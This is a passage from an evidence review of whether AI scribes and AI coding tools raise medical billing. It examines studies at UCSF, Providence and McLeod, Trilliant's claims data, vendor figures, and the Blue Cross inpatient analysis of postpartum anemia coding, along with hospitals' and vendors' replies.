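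Ratings of note quality are mixed. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers compared AI and clinician notes from the same 18 appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and organization (4.67 against 3.89), but slightly lower for accuracy. The 20 family doctors in *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* rated their notes almost the same before adoption (4.02) and after (4.05).

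Underhill, Bracamonte and Pullins (2026) argue in *Reclaiming the Clinical Story* that ambient AI can restore the patient's story, which templates designed for billing had pushed out of family medicine notes. This is plausible if the scribe replaces the template, but if a practice keeps the template and adds the story, the next doctor has to read both.

### What clinicians say about each other's notes

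Clinicians online are often less enthusiastic about AI notes when they have to read someone else's. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analyzes 484 comments from 120 Reddit threads posted between October 2020 and February 2026. One of the most popular comments came from someone who had been excited about a new scribe "until I read some of my partners' notes." Another commenter complained about a note with two separate histories of the same illness. A third commenter predicted that "you'll just use AI to parse other people's verbose AI-generated notes."

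The more specific complaints are that the extra text displaces useful information. A doctor who saw a child with a metabolic disease said the scribe listed every manifestation of the disease as a separate problem with its own plan, but captured none of their half-hour discussion, which was the most important part. Others said AI notes all sounded alike and lacked the occasional personal detail that helps a doctor remember a patient months later.

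One commenter wanted an AI note for "our billing overlords" and a separate section where physicians could write what other physicians need. Patients would presumably be able to read both. Some clinicians report that patients like a detailed account of the visit, but details useful to a specialist may offend or frighten the patient.

Reddit users aren't a representative sample, and people with a complaint have more reason to post. The comments are good evidence of the kinds of problems that occur, but not of how often they occur. One clinician called the AI's notes "almost a little too good," but the comments don't show that longer notes led to overbilling.

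### Does England show that billing is the cause?

English general practices receive most of their core funding per registered patient, so an extra line in a note doesn't usually raise the price of a visit. English doctors still complain of long AI notes, which suggests that billing isn't the only cause. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) studied a 2025 pilot in two Midlands counties by interviewing 45 people and observing 16 hours of consultations. One general practitioner said it took five minutes to read what had happened at the last consultation, compared with 20 seconds for their own brief notes.

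Many clinicians in the pilot spent substantial time between patients removing irrelevant detail and adding things the scribe had missed, such as drug doses. Several still liked having the detail as protection against legal complaints. A few found that the AI's summaries didn't help them recall the consultation the way their own notes did. No participants supported a full rollout of the integrated scribe at that stage, though most thought the technology would improve.

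So a scribe can produce notes that doctors find too long even where visit-level billing doesn't reward length. Software that records everything said in the room, and a doctor's wish for legal protection, may be enough to make notes too long. But the comparison can't show that billing has no effect in the United States. Cresswell and colleagues didn't compare note lengths, the pilot was small and short, and the products its participants used may differ from American ones. Payment was also a consideration in England, where practice staff wanted the notes to include the right terms for the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays practices extra for meeting standards of care.

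Billing may better explain the length of the notes American doctors wrote before they had scribes. The neurology article cites an estimate that US clinicians do three times as much documentation as those in other medically advanced countries. A Canadian on Reddit said a scribe saved no noticeable time because simple visits there needed only a sentence or two. If English and Canadian notes start out much shorter, the same AI draft will feel like a much larger increase there than in the United States.

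A better test would compare practices within one country. Some American practices receive a fixed sum per patient and others are paid by the visit. Researchers could give both the same scribe and template, then compare drafts and signed notes for similar patients. If only the signed notes were longer in the practices paid by the visit, the clinicians' editing would be the likely reason. If the drafts were longer too, their extra length would have to come from what people said during the visit or from how each practice had set up the software.

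## Do AI scribes raise what is billed for office visits?

A practice that adopts an AI scribe can bill more because its clinicians see more patients or because they bill more per patient. In the first case, the extra money pays for extra appointments. The second is a rise in coding intensity, and the patient may get exactly the same care as before. According to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), studies from insurers attribute higher costs to providers' AI billing tools, while the companies that make the tools blame the billing system itself. The most careful public estimate for office visits comes from a university health system.

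### What happened at UCSF

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) examined outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) from January 2023 to April 1, 2025. UCSF began offering physicians a commercial scribe in August 2023 and expanded access widely in March 2024. The analysis of individual visits covered 1.2 million visits with 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. UCSF did not require adopters to see more patients.

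The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in adopters' billing with the change in other physicians' billing over the same period. If adopters went from 30 to 33 relative value units (RVUs) a week while the others went from 30 to 31, the estimated effect of the scribe would be 2 RVUs rather than 3. The model also adjusted for each physician's usual level of billing, weekly changes that affected everyone, and differences between visits, such as the patient's insurer and whether the patient was new.

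| Outcome | Change with a scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RVUs per visit | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| RVUs per physician per week | +1.81 | 0.86 to 2.75 |
| Visits per physician per week | +0.80 | 0.05 to 1.56 |
| Share of claims with a denial | No difference | |

At Medicare's 2025 rate, the weekly gain is worth $3,044 a year per physician. Holmgren said in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* that the figure is low because office billing is "not the moneymaker for any of these large health systems."

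The study doesn't divide the weekly gain between extra visits and higher billing per visit, but a rough split is possible. UCSF's own summary puts the gains at 5.8 percent for RVUs and 2.8 percent for visits. Those percentages imply a baseline of about 31.2 RVUs and 28.6 visits a week, or 1.09 RVUs per visit. So:

extra visits: 0.80 × 1.09 = 0.87 RVUs a week (48 percent of the gain)

higher billing per visit: 1.81 − 0.87 = 0.94 RVUs a week (52 percent)

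Billing per visit accounts for a larger share of the gain when it is estimated directly. An extra 0.04 RVUs on each of about 29 visits comes to nearly 1.2 RVUs a week, or about two-thirds of the gain. The two methods disagree partly because the per-visit analysis left out some visits, such as those where several clinicians submitted charges. With either method, the split between extra visits and higher billing per visit is very uncertain. Extra visits would explain 3 percent of the gain at the bottom of the confidence interval for their number and 94 percent at the top.

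The change per visit is small. Moving one visit in 30 from 99213 to 99214 would add about 0.04 RVUs to the average. But the implied baseline of 1.09 RVUs per visit is oddly low, since even a 99212 is worth 1.78 total RVUs. Many of the visits may have had little or no charge, or the study may have counted only work RVUs, the part of each code's weight that pays for the clinician's labor. If it counted only work RVUs, the $3,044 leaves out the rest of the payment, and the share of visits that moved up a level would be roughly twice as large.

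The main weakness is that physicians chose whether to use a scribe. The model controls for differences between physicians that stay the same over time, and adopters' billing was not diverging from other physicians' before they adopted. But a physician who was about to take on more patients, or who had just started paying more attention to billing, might have been more likely to sign up. Holmgren and colleagues name self-selection as a limitation and call for randomized or natural experiments.

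The model could also have underestimated any effect of scribes on billing. It adjusted for how sick each patient was, using a score built from the previous year's diagnoses. If scribes led physicians to record more diagnoses, their patients would look sicker at later visits, and some of the higher billing would appear to come from illness instead of the scribes.

Two Stanford physicians, Shreya Shah and Patricia Garcia, wrote in an accompanying editorial that scribes can raise financial productivity "without compromising billing integrity," according to Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*. The denial rate is weak evidence for that, because insurers usually pay without seeing the note and could accept an exaggerated claim as readily as an accurate one. The study does not establish whether the extra RVUs came from more services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

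### Other studies from 2026

In the five-institution study described earlier, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues estimated the extra revenue at $167 a month per adopter (95 percent confidence interval $87 to $248). They multiplied each clinician's visits at each level by Medicare's 2025 prices. This is not an independent check on the UCSF result, because UCSF supplied 552 of the 1,809 adopters.

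The $167 combines extra visits with any change in visit level. Adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week, or about 2.1 a month. At Medicare's 2026 price for a 99213, those visits would bring in about $200. The extra visits could therefore account for the whole $167, but the estimate of their number is too imprecise to rule out a rise in billing per visit. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that both more visits and more level 4 and 5 codes may have contributed.

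Providence, a health system based in Washington State, found the opposite pattern, with more RVUs but no more appointments per day. In Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*, the researcher Robyn Husa described an immediate increase of "about seven" RVUs when clinicians began using DAX. Husa didn't say whether that was per week or per month, so it can't be compared with UCSF's 1.81.

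If the number of appointments didn't change, the increase must have come from more billing per appointment. Husa attributes it to clinicians having time to provide more services, such as tests and referrals, to patients with complex needs. Billing visits at higher levels would also raise total RVUs, so the total doesn't show which caused the increase. The study used an interrupted time series, which compares clinicians with their own earlier records. This avoids comparing clinicians who are enthusiastic about scribes with those who are skeptical, but the effect of another change at the same time could look like an effect of the scribe.

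The gain may also grow as clinicians get used to the software. In a study of academic primary care at one health system, financial productivity was 1.5 percent higher on day 10, a difference that could be due to chance, and 12.1 percent higher on day 50 (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 18.9) (I.M. Matters, 2025). The tool combined AI with human scribes, and the researchers also warn of selection bias. At UCSF, RVUs also rose over time after adoption.

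Randomized trials would avoid self-selection, but the ones published so far mainly measured time and burnout. The Wisconsin trial had 66 clinicians, so it would also have been unlikely to detect a change as small as the one at UCSF.

### A pilot at McLeod Health

Most of these studies come from large academic centers, but McLeod Health is a nonprofit, nonacademic system of seven hospitals that serves 18 counties in North and South Carolina. Frost (2026), in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, describes how McLeod chose a scribe and tested it for 90 days, starting in October 2024.

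Billing influenced McLeod's choice of AI scribe. Four vendors' scribes recorded simulated visits, and a panel that included physicians and revenue staff ranked the notes without knowing which scribe had written them. One scribe's notes came second, with 44 points to the leader's 57, but McLeod chose it after a demonstration in which physicians preferred it and technical reviewers favored its wider range of functions, including voice-guided help with billing and coding.

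Forty-nine clinicians joined the pilot, and the analysis covered the 23 who used the scribe enough and had enough earlier data. For established patients, the share of level 4 visits rose from 60.9 to 64.7 percent (P = .05). Level 3 visits fell from 28.5 to 26.1 percent and level 5 visits from 7.1 to 6.7 percent, but both declines could be due to chance. Visits by established patients rose 8.5 percent. McLeod's leaders had told clinicians to use any time they saved to cut after-hours work rather than to see more patients.

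Frost estimates a total gain of $2,629 a month per clinician at McLeod. Only $379 (14 percent) of that came from higher visit levels, and the rest depended on extra visits. That share is much smaller than UCSF's, but the coding gain per visit is similar. It is about $1.60 per established visit at McLeod, if its visit counts are monthly, as the revenue figures imply, and about $1.30 (0.04 RVUs) at UCSF. The two health systems differ far more in how many visits they added.

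The McLeod figures are much less reliable than UCSF's. The pilot had no comparison group, and Frost acknowledges that seasonal changes could have contributed. An autumn rise in appointments would have looked like an effect of the scribe. McLeod also picked clinicians who were already among the fastest at documentation, then analyzed only those who used the tool regularly. The vendor, Suki, supplied the data summaries for the financial analysis, and a co-author checked them against McLeod's own records and found no discrepancies. Frost was invited to join Suki's advisory board after submitting the paper.

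### Six health systems, 2018 to 2024

Trilliant Health, a health data company, reported the largest increases in visit levels. It examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting ambient scribes. It counted codes 99204 and 99205 as high-level visits for new patients, and 99214 and 99215 for established patients.

| Health system | New patients, high-level share, 2018 to 2024 | Established patients, high-level share, 2018 to 2024 |
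|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% to 64.8% | 59.8% to 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% to 57.6% | 40.9% to 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% to 80.0% | 65.3% to 72.9% |
| D | 44.5% to 63.7% | 50.4% to 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% to 67.0% | 56.6% to 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% to 60.2% | 47.8% to 57.7% |

Trilliant summarizes these as increases of 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established patients. The increases are real and large, but we can't tell from them how much the scribes contributed.

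The period begins years before most clinicians had a scribe that used a large language model. It also includes January 2021, when Medicare stopped using the history and examination to set the visit level. Suppose a doctor made a moderately complex decision about a new patient in 2020 but recorded only a brief examination. The old rules could limit that visit to code 99203. A year later, the same visit with the same note could qualify for 99204, even if the doctor had no scribe.

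The old rules were also stricter for new patients. The history, examination and decision-making all had to reach the level billed, while two of the three were enough for established patients. Removing the history and examination requirements therefore allowed more new-patient visits to be billed at a higher level. That fits Trilliant's finding of larger rises for new patients, which a scribe alone would not obviously produce.

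Trilliant did not compare the six systems with health systems that had no scribes, but its earlier research allows a rough comparison. Across US physician offices, the share of visits billed as 99214 rose 6.5 points in five years, from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45.0 percent in 2023. That is not far below the 7 to 12 points that the six systems gained in six years for two codes, so much of their increase was probably part of a wider trend.

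A second comparison starts in 2021, after the rule change. By 2024, the share of high-level visits by established patients had risen in every broad group of diagnoses, from about 2 percentage points for ear and skin diseases to 9.5 for mental and behavioral disorders and 16.3 for "factors influencing health status," a category that includes checkups. This is better evidence of a continuing trend, but clinicians were still getting used to the new rules in 2021. The comparison also doesn't separate visits with a scribe from visits without one.

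Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, acknowledged in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that the six systems adopted scribes at different times. Trilliant's "hunch" is that the software corrected years of undercoding. Trilliant's main customers, hospitals and health systems, would welcome that explanation. The different adoption dates could help test whether scribes caused a jump in billing. If they did, each system's billing should have risen soon after it adopted them.

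### Figures from vendors and their customers

The most impressive numbers usually come from companies that sell scribes or health systems that buy them. Dai and colleagues cite the first three examples below. The fourth appears in *Administrative AI* (2026), a summary by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) of a workshop it ran.

| Health system and scribe | Reported change | Who produced the figure |
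|---|---|---|
| Riverside Health, Abridge | 11% more work RVUs and 14% more diagnoses per visit of the kind that count toward risk scores | Abridge |
| Northwestern Medicine, DAX Copilot | More high-level visits on average | Microsoft and Northwestern |
| Texas Oncology, ambient scribe | Diagnoses per visit up from 3.0 to 4.1 | Doshi and colleagues, in a 2024 conference abstract |
| Unnamed multihospital system, Suki | $1,004 more revenue per provider per month | KLAS, in a validation report on Suki's website |

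PHTI attributes the last figure to "one multihospital health system" and discloses only in an endnote that KLAS produced it for a report on returns from Suki's product. PHTI also says that level 4 visits by established patients rose by 7 percent and level 5 visits by 5 percent. If level 4 visits started at 50 percent of the total, a 7 percent increase could mean a rise to 53.5 percent or to 57 percent, depending on whether KLAS calculated a relative change or a change in percentage points.

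Even if these figures are accurate, the published cases could show much larger gains than a typical buyer would get, because vendors have little reason to publish a customer's disappointing result. The Suki customer's gain of $1,004 a month is about four times UCSF's and six times the average at the five academic centers.

The number of diagnoses is also a poor guide to the price of a visit. Two stable chronic illnesses are enough to rate a patient's problems as moderate, and a third does not raise that rating. Texas Oncology's additional diagnosis may have changed the price of only a few visits, especially if cancer patients already qualified for high levels. At Riverside, the extra diagnoses matter most for Medicare Advantage risk scores.

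PHTI nevertheless concludes that providers' use of AI "is increasing billing intensity and inflating medical spending." Insurers at its workshop said coding intensity rose as soon as health systems switched the tools on. They may be right, since they see claims before researchers do, but they also have an interest in the answer. PHTI acknowledges that the available claims data don't yet capture the full effect, and that higher-level visits had been growing for a decade, partly because patients were getting older and sicker.

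### What higher billing could do to spending

If the small increase at UCSF, 0.04 RVUs per visit, applied everywhere, every million office visits would cost about $1.3 million more at Medicare's rate. Oakes gives the example of a visit that used to cost $100 and now costs $130, although the patient had the same conversation and treatment.

Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash, health policy researchers at the University of Minnesota, argue in *JAMA Health Forum* that scribes may have unintended effects on billing. Neprash explains in NIHCM Foundation's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher* that scribes could lower spending if they reduce burnout and fewer clinicians quit. But she says so many scribes now come with billing tools that they may raise spending instead, and some vendors advertise that their products can maximize the number and severity of recorded diagnoses.

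The price of the software adds pressure to bill more. Neprash puts it at $300 to $500 per user per month, which is more than the $254 a month that UCSF's physicians gained. At Medicare's rates, a clinician could cover that price with four to six extra visits a month at 99213, or by billing 8 to 13 existing visits as 99214 instead. Billing a higher code doesn't require the time and appointment slots that extra visits do. A health system that values lower burnout may willingly pay the difference, and none of the five academic centers required clinicians to book more patients.

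Neprash is also concerned about surprise bills. Most insurance covers a preventive checkup at no charge to the patient. If the patient mentions a sore knee and the scribe documents the discussion in detail, the practice may have enough to bill for a problem-based visit, which can carry a copayment. The patient may not find out until the bill arrives. Even if the bill follows the rules, it could make the patient less willing to mention a sore knee next time. The large rise in high-level visits in the diagnostic category that includes checkups makes this worth investigating, but Trilliant's data don't include what those patients paid or whether they expected the charge.

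Nong and Neprash are leading a national study of this question, funded by the NIHCM Foundation. McDill (2026) reports in *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence* that they will use Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes. They will measure how many patients clinicians see, how intensively they code (including diagnoses per visit and the share of high-level visits), and how much Medicare spends in total and per visit. They also plan to estimate how much of any rise in spending comes from extra visits and how much from coding, which is very uncertain in UCSF's data. The researchers expected to finish in December 2026.

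Comparing whole health systems would reduce the bias from doctors volunteering to use scribes, because a system's adoption date doesn't depend on any one doctor's enthusiasm. But systems also choose when to adopt, and one that buys a scribe may also be hiring coders or retraining its staff. Many clinicians with access rarely turn the scribe on, so the average change across a system could be much smaller than the change among regular users. Claims contain codes but no record of the conversation, so the study could show a clear rise in 99214s but not whether the visits justified that code.

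## Do AI coding tools raise hospital bills for the same care?

One more listed diagnosis can raise the payment for a hospital admission by far more than the $40 or so at stake in an office visit. At Medicare's rates, the anemia code described earlier raises the payment for a cesarean by over $1,000.

Insurers say AI coding tools have raised their costs by increasing hospital bills for the same care. Their most detailed evidence is a March 2026 study that Wennberg and colleagues wrote for Blue Health Intelligence, the data company of the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. The researchers looked for discordant coding, a rise in recorded severity without the rise in treatment that would normally accompany it.

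Discordant coding isn't always upcoding. If a hospital starts recording mild anemia that it used to ignore, the new codes may be correct, but the insurer still pays more for the same care.

### How the study measured complexity and cost

The study used commercial inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025. It covered only DRGs that have more than one severity tier, and only hospitals with at least 500 admissions over the three years. An admission counted as complex if its DRG indicated a complication or comorbidity, whether major or not.

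To estimate the cost, Wennberg and colleagues compared what insurers paid in 2024–2025 with what they would have paid if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. In simplified form:

extra spending = admissions × rise in complex share × extra price of a complex admission

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions, and a complex one costs $15,000 and a simple one $10,000. If the complex share rises from 50 to 55 percent, the extra spending is 1,000 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $250,000. This method usefully leaves out ordinary price increases, but it doesn't measure how sick the patients were. The answer would still be $250,000 if 50 more of them really had complications.

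Inpatient costs per member rose about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024 in plans with roughly 62 million members. Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the increase to coding intensity, or about $1.80 for every $100 of inpatient costs in 2023. They describe this as coding without a corresponding increase in care, but they compared codes with treatment for only one diagnosis, anemia after childbirth.

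### Were the fastest-growing hospitals catching up?

The study separated the tenth of hospitals with the biggest rise in complex admissions from the other nine-tenths.

| Share of admissions coded as complex | Spring 2022 | End of 2023 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest-growing 10% of hospitals | 46.8% | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Other 90% | 51.2% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

The fast growers gained 13 percentage points and the others gained 4.2. The fast growers started 4.4 points below the others, so some of their rise could be a correction of earlier undercoding. They finished 4.4 points above the others, so about half of their additional growth went beyond closing the original gap.

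These hospitals may have finished higher without exaggerating. Some may treat sicker patients, and a hospital that opened an intensive care unit during those years could easily be in the fast group. The other 90 percent may also still be undercoding, which would make their level a poor target.

Luck is probably not the main reason this group grew quickly, although sorting hospitals by growth would produce a fast-growing group even if much of the variation were luck. A hospital with 500 admissions over three years has only about 42 per quarter, so its complex share could often swing by 10 points between two quarters by chance. But the group's share rose fairly steadily over the three years, and Becker's *BCBS study* reports that the increase in anemia coding, at least, was concentrated at large health systems, where chance matters less.

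### Anemia after childbirth

The maternity data are the strongest part of the study because they compare a diagnosis with a treatment. Wennberg and colleagues regrouped hospitals using a 30 percent cutoff for growth in their coding of postpartum anemia, and counted blood transfusions in the same claims. The last column below is the first divided by the second.

| Hospitals and period | Admissions coded with anemia | Admissions with a transfusion | Anemia codes per transfusion |
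|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, spring 2022 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 5.0 |
| Fast growth, early 2025 | 12.3% | 1.2% | 10.3 |
| Slow growth, spring 2022 | 7.9% | 1.1% | 7.2 |
| Slow growth, early 2025 | 8.2% | 1.1% | 7.5 |

Transfusion rates at the fast-growing hospitals rose by half, from a low base, while anemia codes tripled. Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rates relatively flat, but the rise means serious bleeding may have increased modestly. Such an increase can't account for most of the new codes.

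These hospitals also seem to have been undercoding in 2022, when they recorded fewer anemia cases per transfusion than the others. If they had matched the other hospitals' rate of 7.5 codes per transfusion, about 9 percent of their maternity admissions would have had the diagnosis in 2025, instead of the actual 12.3 percent. By this rough estimate, catching up explains about 5 points of the 8.3-point rise.

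Hospital experts object to using transfusions as the test. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association pointed out in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors manage many cases with iron, medication, monitoring or observation instead. Keisha Downes, who oversees part of the billing process at the Massachusetts health system Beth Israel Lahey Health, called a transfusion "one possible intervention, not the diagnostic threshold" (Gale, 2026, *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges*).

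They are right about the coding rules, which require only that the condition affected care. A woman with low hemoglobin who gets iron and an extra blood test can meet that standard without a transfusion.

But transfusions are still informative about the trend, because if more women were bleeding heavily, more should have needed blood. The nearly flat transfusion rate suggests that most of the new codes describe mild anemia or no real anemia, though it doesn't show which. Either way, the hospitals were probably billing more for much the same care.

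In RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, Cheryl Ericson, a nurse and documentation specialist, rejects the transfusion test but agrees that some hospitals may over-report this anemia and that some consulting companies have "pushed the boundaries" of when to record it. She would not prompt a doctor about the diagnosis if the only evidence were a routine daily blood count, because the hospital would have done that test anyway. Her standard depends on whether the patient got more than routine care, which a transfusion shows for only the most serious cases.

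The insurers could look at other signs of care, such as length of stay, which is easy to find in claims. Ericson explains that Medicare's original criteria for a listed complication included whether it would lengthen the stay by at least a day in at least 75 percent of patients. Wennberg and colleagues don't report length of stay. If the women with newly coded anemia went home as soon as other mothers did, the case that hospitals were charging more for the same care would be stronger.

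### One audit of the charts

Auditors have to check a patient's chart to tell whether she had anemia, because claims can't show this. One Blue Cross plan audited maternity cases at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers in the growth of complex coding. The share of the system's maternity admissions coded with this anemia rose from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. The plan's reviewers, who included an obstetrician, found that fewer than 20 percent of the coded cases met established clinical criteria.

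If the audited charts were typical, fewer than 4.7 percent (20 percent of 23.5 percent) of the system's maternity patients had anemia that met the criteria. The 2022 rate of 2.9 percent may have been a little low, but it was much closer to the true rate than the 2024 rate was. This is the best evidence that at least one hospital system was recording a diagnosis that most of the patients given it didn't have.

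The plan picked an extreme case, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for other hospitals. The plan also had a financial interest in the result. Wennberg and colleagues don't give the number of charts or the hemoglobin level that the reviewers required, and a stricter cutoff would make more codes fail. The plan didn't audit an ordinary hospital for comparison either. If half of the anemia codes at a slow-growing hospital also failed, the outlier would look less unusual.

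BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* describes a similar pattern. The plan's costs for a blood problem in new mothers rose by more than $2.6 million between 2021 and 2024, while use of the expected treatments changed little. This is weaker evidence than the audit, because higher prices can also raise costs.

### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade group, rejects the idea that AI has inflated bills. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise in recorded severity to older and sicker patients, the movement of simpler care out of hospitals, and more accurate documentation. Some of these explanations can be tested against the insurers' data.

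Older and sicker patients could explain a gradual rise, and perhaps much of the 4.2-point increase at the 90 percent of hospitals where the rise was slower. They are a poor explanation for the 13-point increase at the other 10 percent, unless those hospitals' patients changed much faster. Aging can't explain why the rate of anemia among women giving birth tripled in three years.

The hospital association also cites a rise of about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 in hospitals' case-mix index, the average DRG weight of a hospital's admissions. This increase can't settle the dispute, because hospitals' own coding determines those weights and the index would rise whether patients got sicker or coders listed more complications.

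The movement of simpler care to outpatient settings is a better objection, because it can make the cost estimate too high. Suppose the hospital with 1,000 admissions, half of them complex, starts treating 100 of its simple cases as outpatients. Complex cases now make up 500 of its 900 admissions, or 55.6 percent. No patient's diagnosis changed, and the insurer's inpatient bill fell, but the simplified formula above would still give $250,000 in extra spending (900 × 0.0556 × $5,000).

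Insurers could check for this by counting complex admissions per 1,000 members instead of their share of all admissions. If that number stayed the same while the share rose, the missing simple cases would explain the rise. Wennberg and colleagues publish only the share. That explanation doesn't work for childbirth, though, because hospitals haven't moved ordinary births to outpatient clinics on any large scale.

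The hospital association also cites changes to the coding rules as an explanation. The new rules for evaluation and management codes may well have affected outpatient bills, as the previous section described, but they can't explain the inpatient results because those codes don't determine the DRG for a hospital stay.

Better documentation is the hardest explanation to test with claims, because a newly recorded real illness and an invented one produce the same code. Downes thinks people should ask why hospitals under-recorded severity for so long. Ericson suggests that national safety measures on bleeding in childbirth may have made staff more alert to it. If so, most hospitals should have recorded more anemia, but the rate barely changed at the slow-growing ones. Perhaps their recording had already improved before 2022, which would fit their higher starting rate.

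Hemoglobin results would help answer this question. Among mothers with the same lowest hemoglobin and the same amount of blood loss, researchers could compare how often each hospital recorded anemia before and after it started using a coding tool.

### The vendors' reply

LaPointe reports that companies selling coding tools say the tools correct years of under-documentation. These companies also advertise higher revenue, which supports part of the insurers' case. Wennberg and colleagues collected examples. SmarterDx, whose software searches charts for missed diagnoses before the hospital sends the bill, advertises $5.3 million a year in new revenue at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and $11.3 million at McLaren Health Care. Ambience reports a 4 percent increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health in California.

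If these figures are right, the tools raise what hospitals collect, and the disagreement is over how many of the added diagnoses are true and useful. Correcting the record should sometimes lower a bill, so a vendor could help settle the disagreement by publishing how many diagnoses its software removed as well as how many it added.

Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals used to miss, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). But some, Whaley said, "clinically just don't really matter" and still raise the payment. In such cases, the vendor's claim that the code is accurate and the insurer's complaint that it paid more for nothing can both be true.

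In Becker's *UnitedHealthcare CEO*, Tim Noel, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, predicts that AI's effect on costs "will get to saturation." A plateau would fit the vendors' explanation, because hospitals can run out of missed diagnoses to find. It would also fit exaggeration, because the share of patients listed with a condition such as anemia can't exceed 100 percent. The level at which coding stops rising will therefore be more informative than the plateau itself. Coding was still rising at the fastest-growing hospitals in early 2025.

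### How much of the rise comes from AI?

The study grouped hospitals by how fast their coding grew, not by whether they used AI. DHInsights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) points out that the study doesn't identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. To link that growth to AI, Wennberg and colleagues rely on timing and a list of press releases from vendors and health systems.

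The timing only partly supports AI as the cause. The analysis treats 2022–2023 as a period before significant AI adoption, but the fastest-growing hospitals had already seen 7.4 points of their 13-point rise by the end of 2023. A few health systems adopted AI tools early, including John Muir, which began using Ambience's in 2023. Unless many of the fastest-growing hospitals were also early adopters, something other than AI probably started the rise.

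AI use was also too common to explain why only some hospitals changed so much. Wennberg and colleagues cite a survey of 43 nonprofit health systems in the fall of 2024, in which 45 percent were testing or fully deploying autonomous coding. If the hospitals in the study were similar, many of those with slow growth had these tools too. How a hospital sets up its software and what it asks its staff to look for may matter more than whether it has the tools.

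The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, the insurers' national federation, makes a more direct comparison in *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*. It looked at hospitals that had announced their use of AI, or whose vendors had. At one of them, case complexity rose 6.7 percent after the announcement, compared with 0.9 percent at other hospitals in the same state. This is the right kind of comparison, but one hospital is not much evidence, especially when the association chose which one to report.

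Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, asks why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge from the other. Hashmi allows for "an element of correct coding" but considers technology-assisted upcoding more likely. A hospital could also diverge because it hired more documentation staff or one of the consulting companies that Ericson describes.

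As with office visits, a convincing test would compare bills before and after each hospital turned on its tool with bills from similar hospitals that had not yet done so. Hospitals and vendors know the start dates, but insurers usually have to piece them together from announcements. Researchers would also need to know whether the hospitals had brought in new staff or consultants.

### What the dollar estimates cover

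The Blue Cross estimates are easy to confuse, because they cover different kinds of care, different periods and different groups of insurers.

| Estimate | What it covers | Published |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million | Postpartum anemia codes at the hospitals studied | March 2026 |
| $663 million | Inpatient spending nationwide | March 2026 |
| At least $1.67 billion | Outpatient spending nationwide | March 2026 |
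| $942 million | Inpatient spending by Blue Cross companies in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 | September 2026 |
| $653 million | The part of the $942 million that came from secondary diagnoses | September 2026 |

The widely quoted $2.3 billion is the sum of the $663 million and the $1.67 billion. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* says only that this spending "may be tied" to aggressive coding with AI. Most of the total is outpatient spending, which the study by Wennberg and colleagues didn't examine, so their brief doesn't support that part.

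Even the $22 million is uncertain. Wennberg and colleagues give it as the extra spending over the whole study period, while the association attributes it to a single year in its article. A chart in the article also shows anemia coding at the fast-growing hospitals rising from 3 to 15 percent, rather than from 4.0 to 12.3. The figures may come from different groups of hospitals, but the association doesn't explain the difference.

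The September estimate of $942 million covers only inpatient care, so the closest earlier figure is the $663 million. The new estimate doesn't replace the $2.3 billion or add to it. It is higher than the $663 million, but it uses a different baseline and includes claims through the end of 2025, so we can't tell from these two estimates how fast the problem grew. The $653 million, which is easy to confuse with the $663 million, is only the share from secondary diagnoses.

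In *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, Niasse (2026) reports the new analysis's main example, patients who had major bowel surgery. Among them, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose 55 percent and recorded excess acid in the body rose 33 percent between early 2023 and late 2025. Hashmi said anemia diagnoses also rose, but transfusions did not. These changes are hard to judge without the starting rates, since a 55 percent rise could mean an increase from 2 patients in 100 to about 3.

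The association argues that many secondary diagnoses are easy for AI to find because each can come from a single lab value. That is true of excess acid, which shows up in a blood test, but less true of the blockages, which doctors usually diagnose from symptoms and scans. Software can read scan reports too, though.

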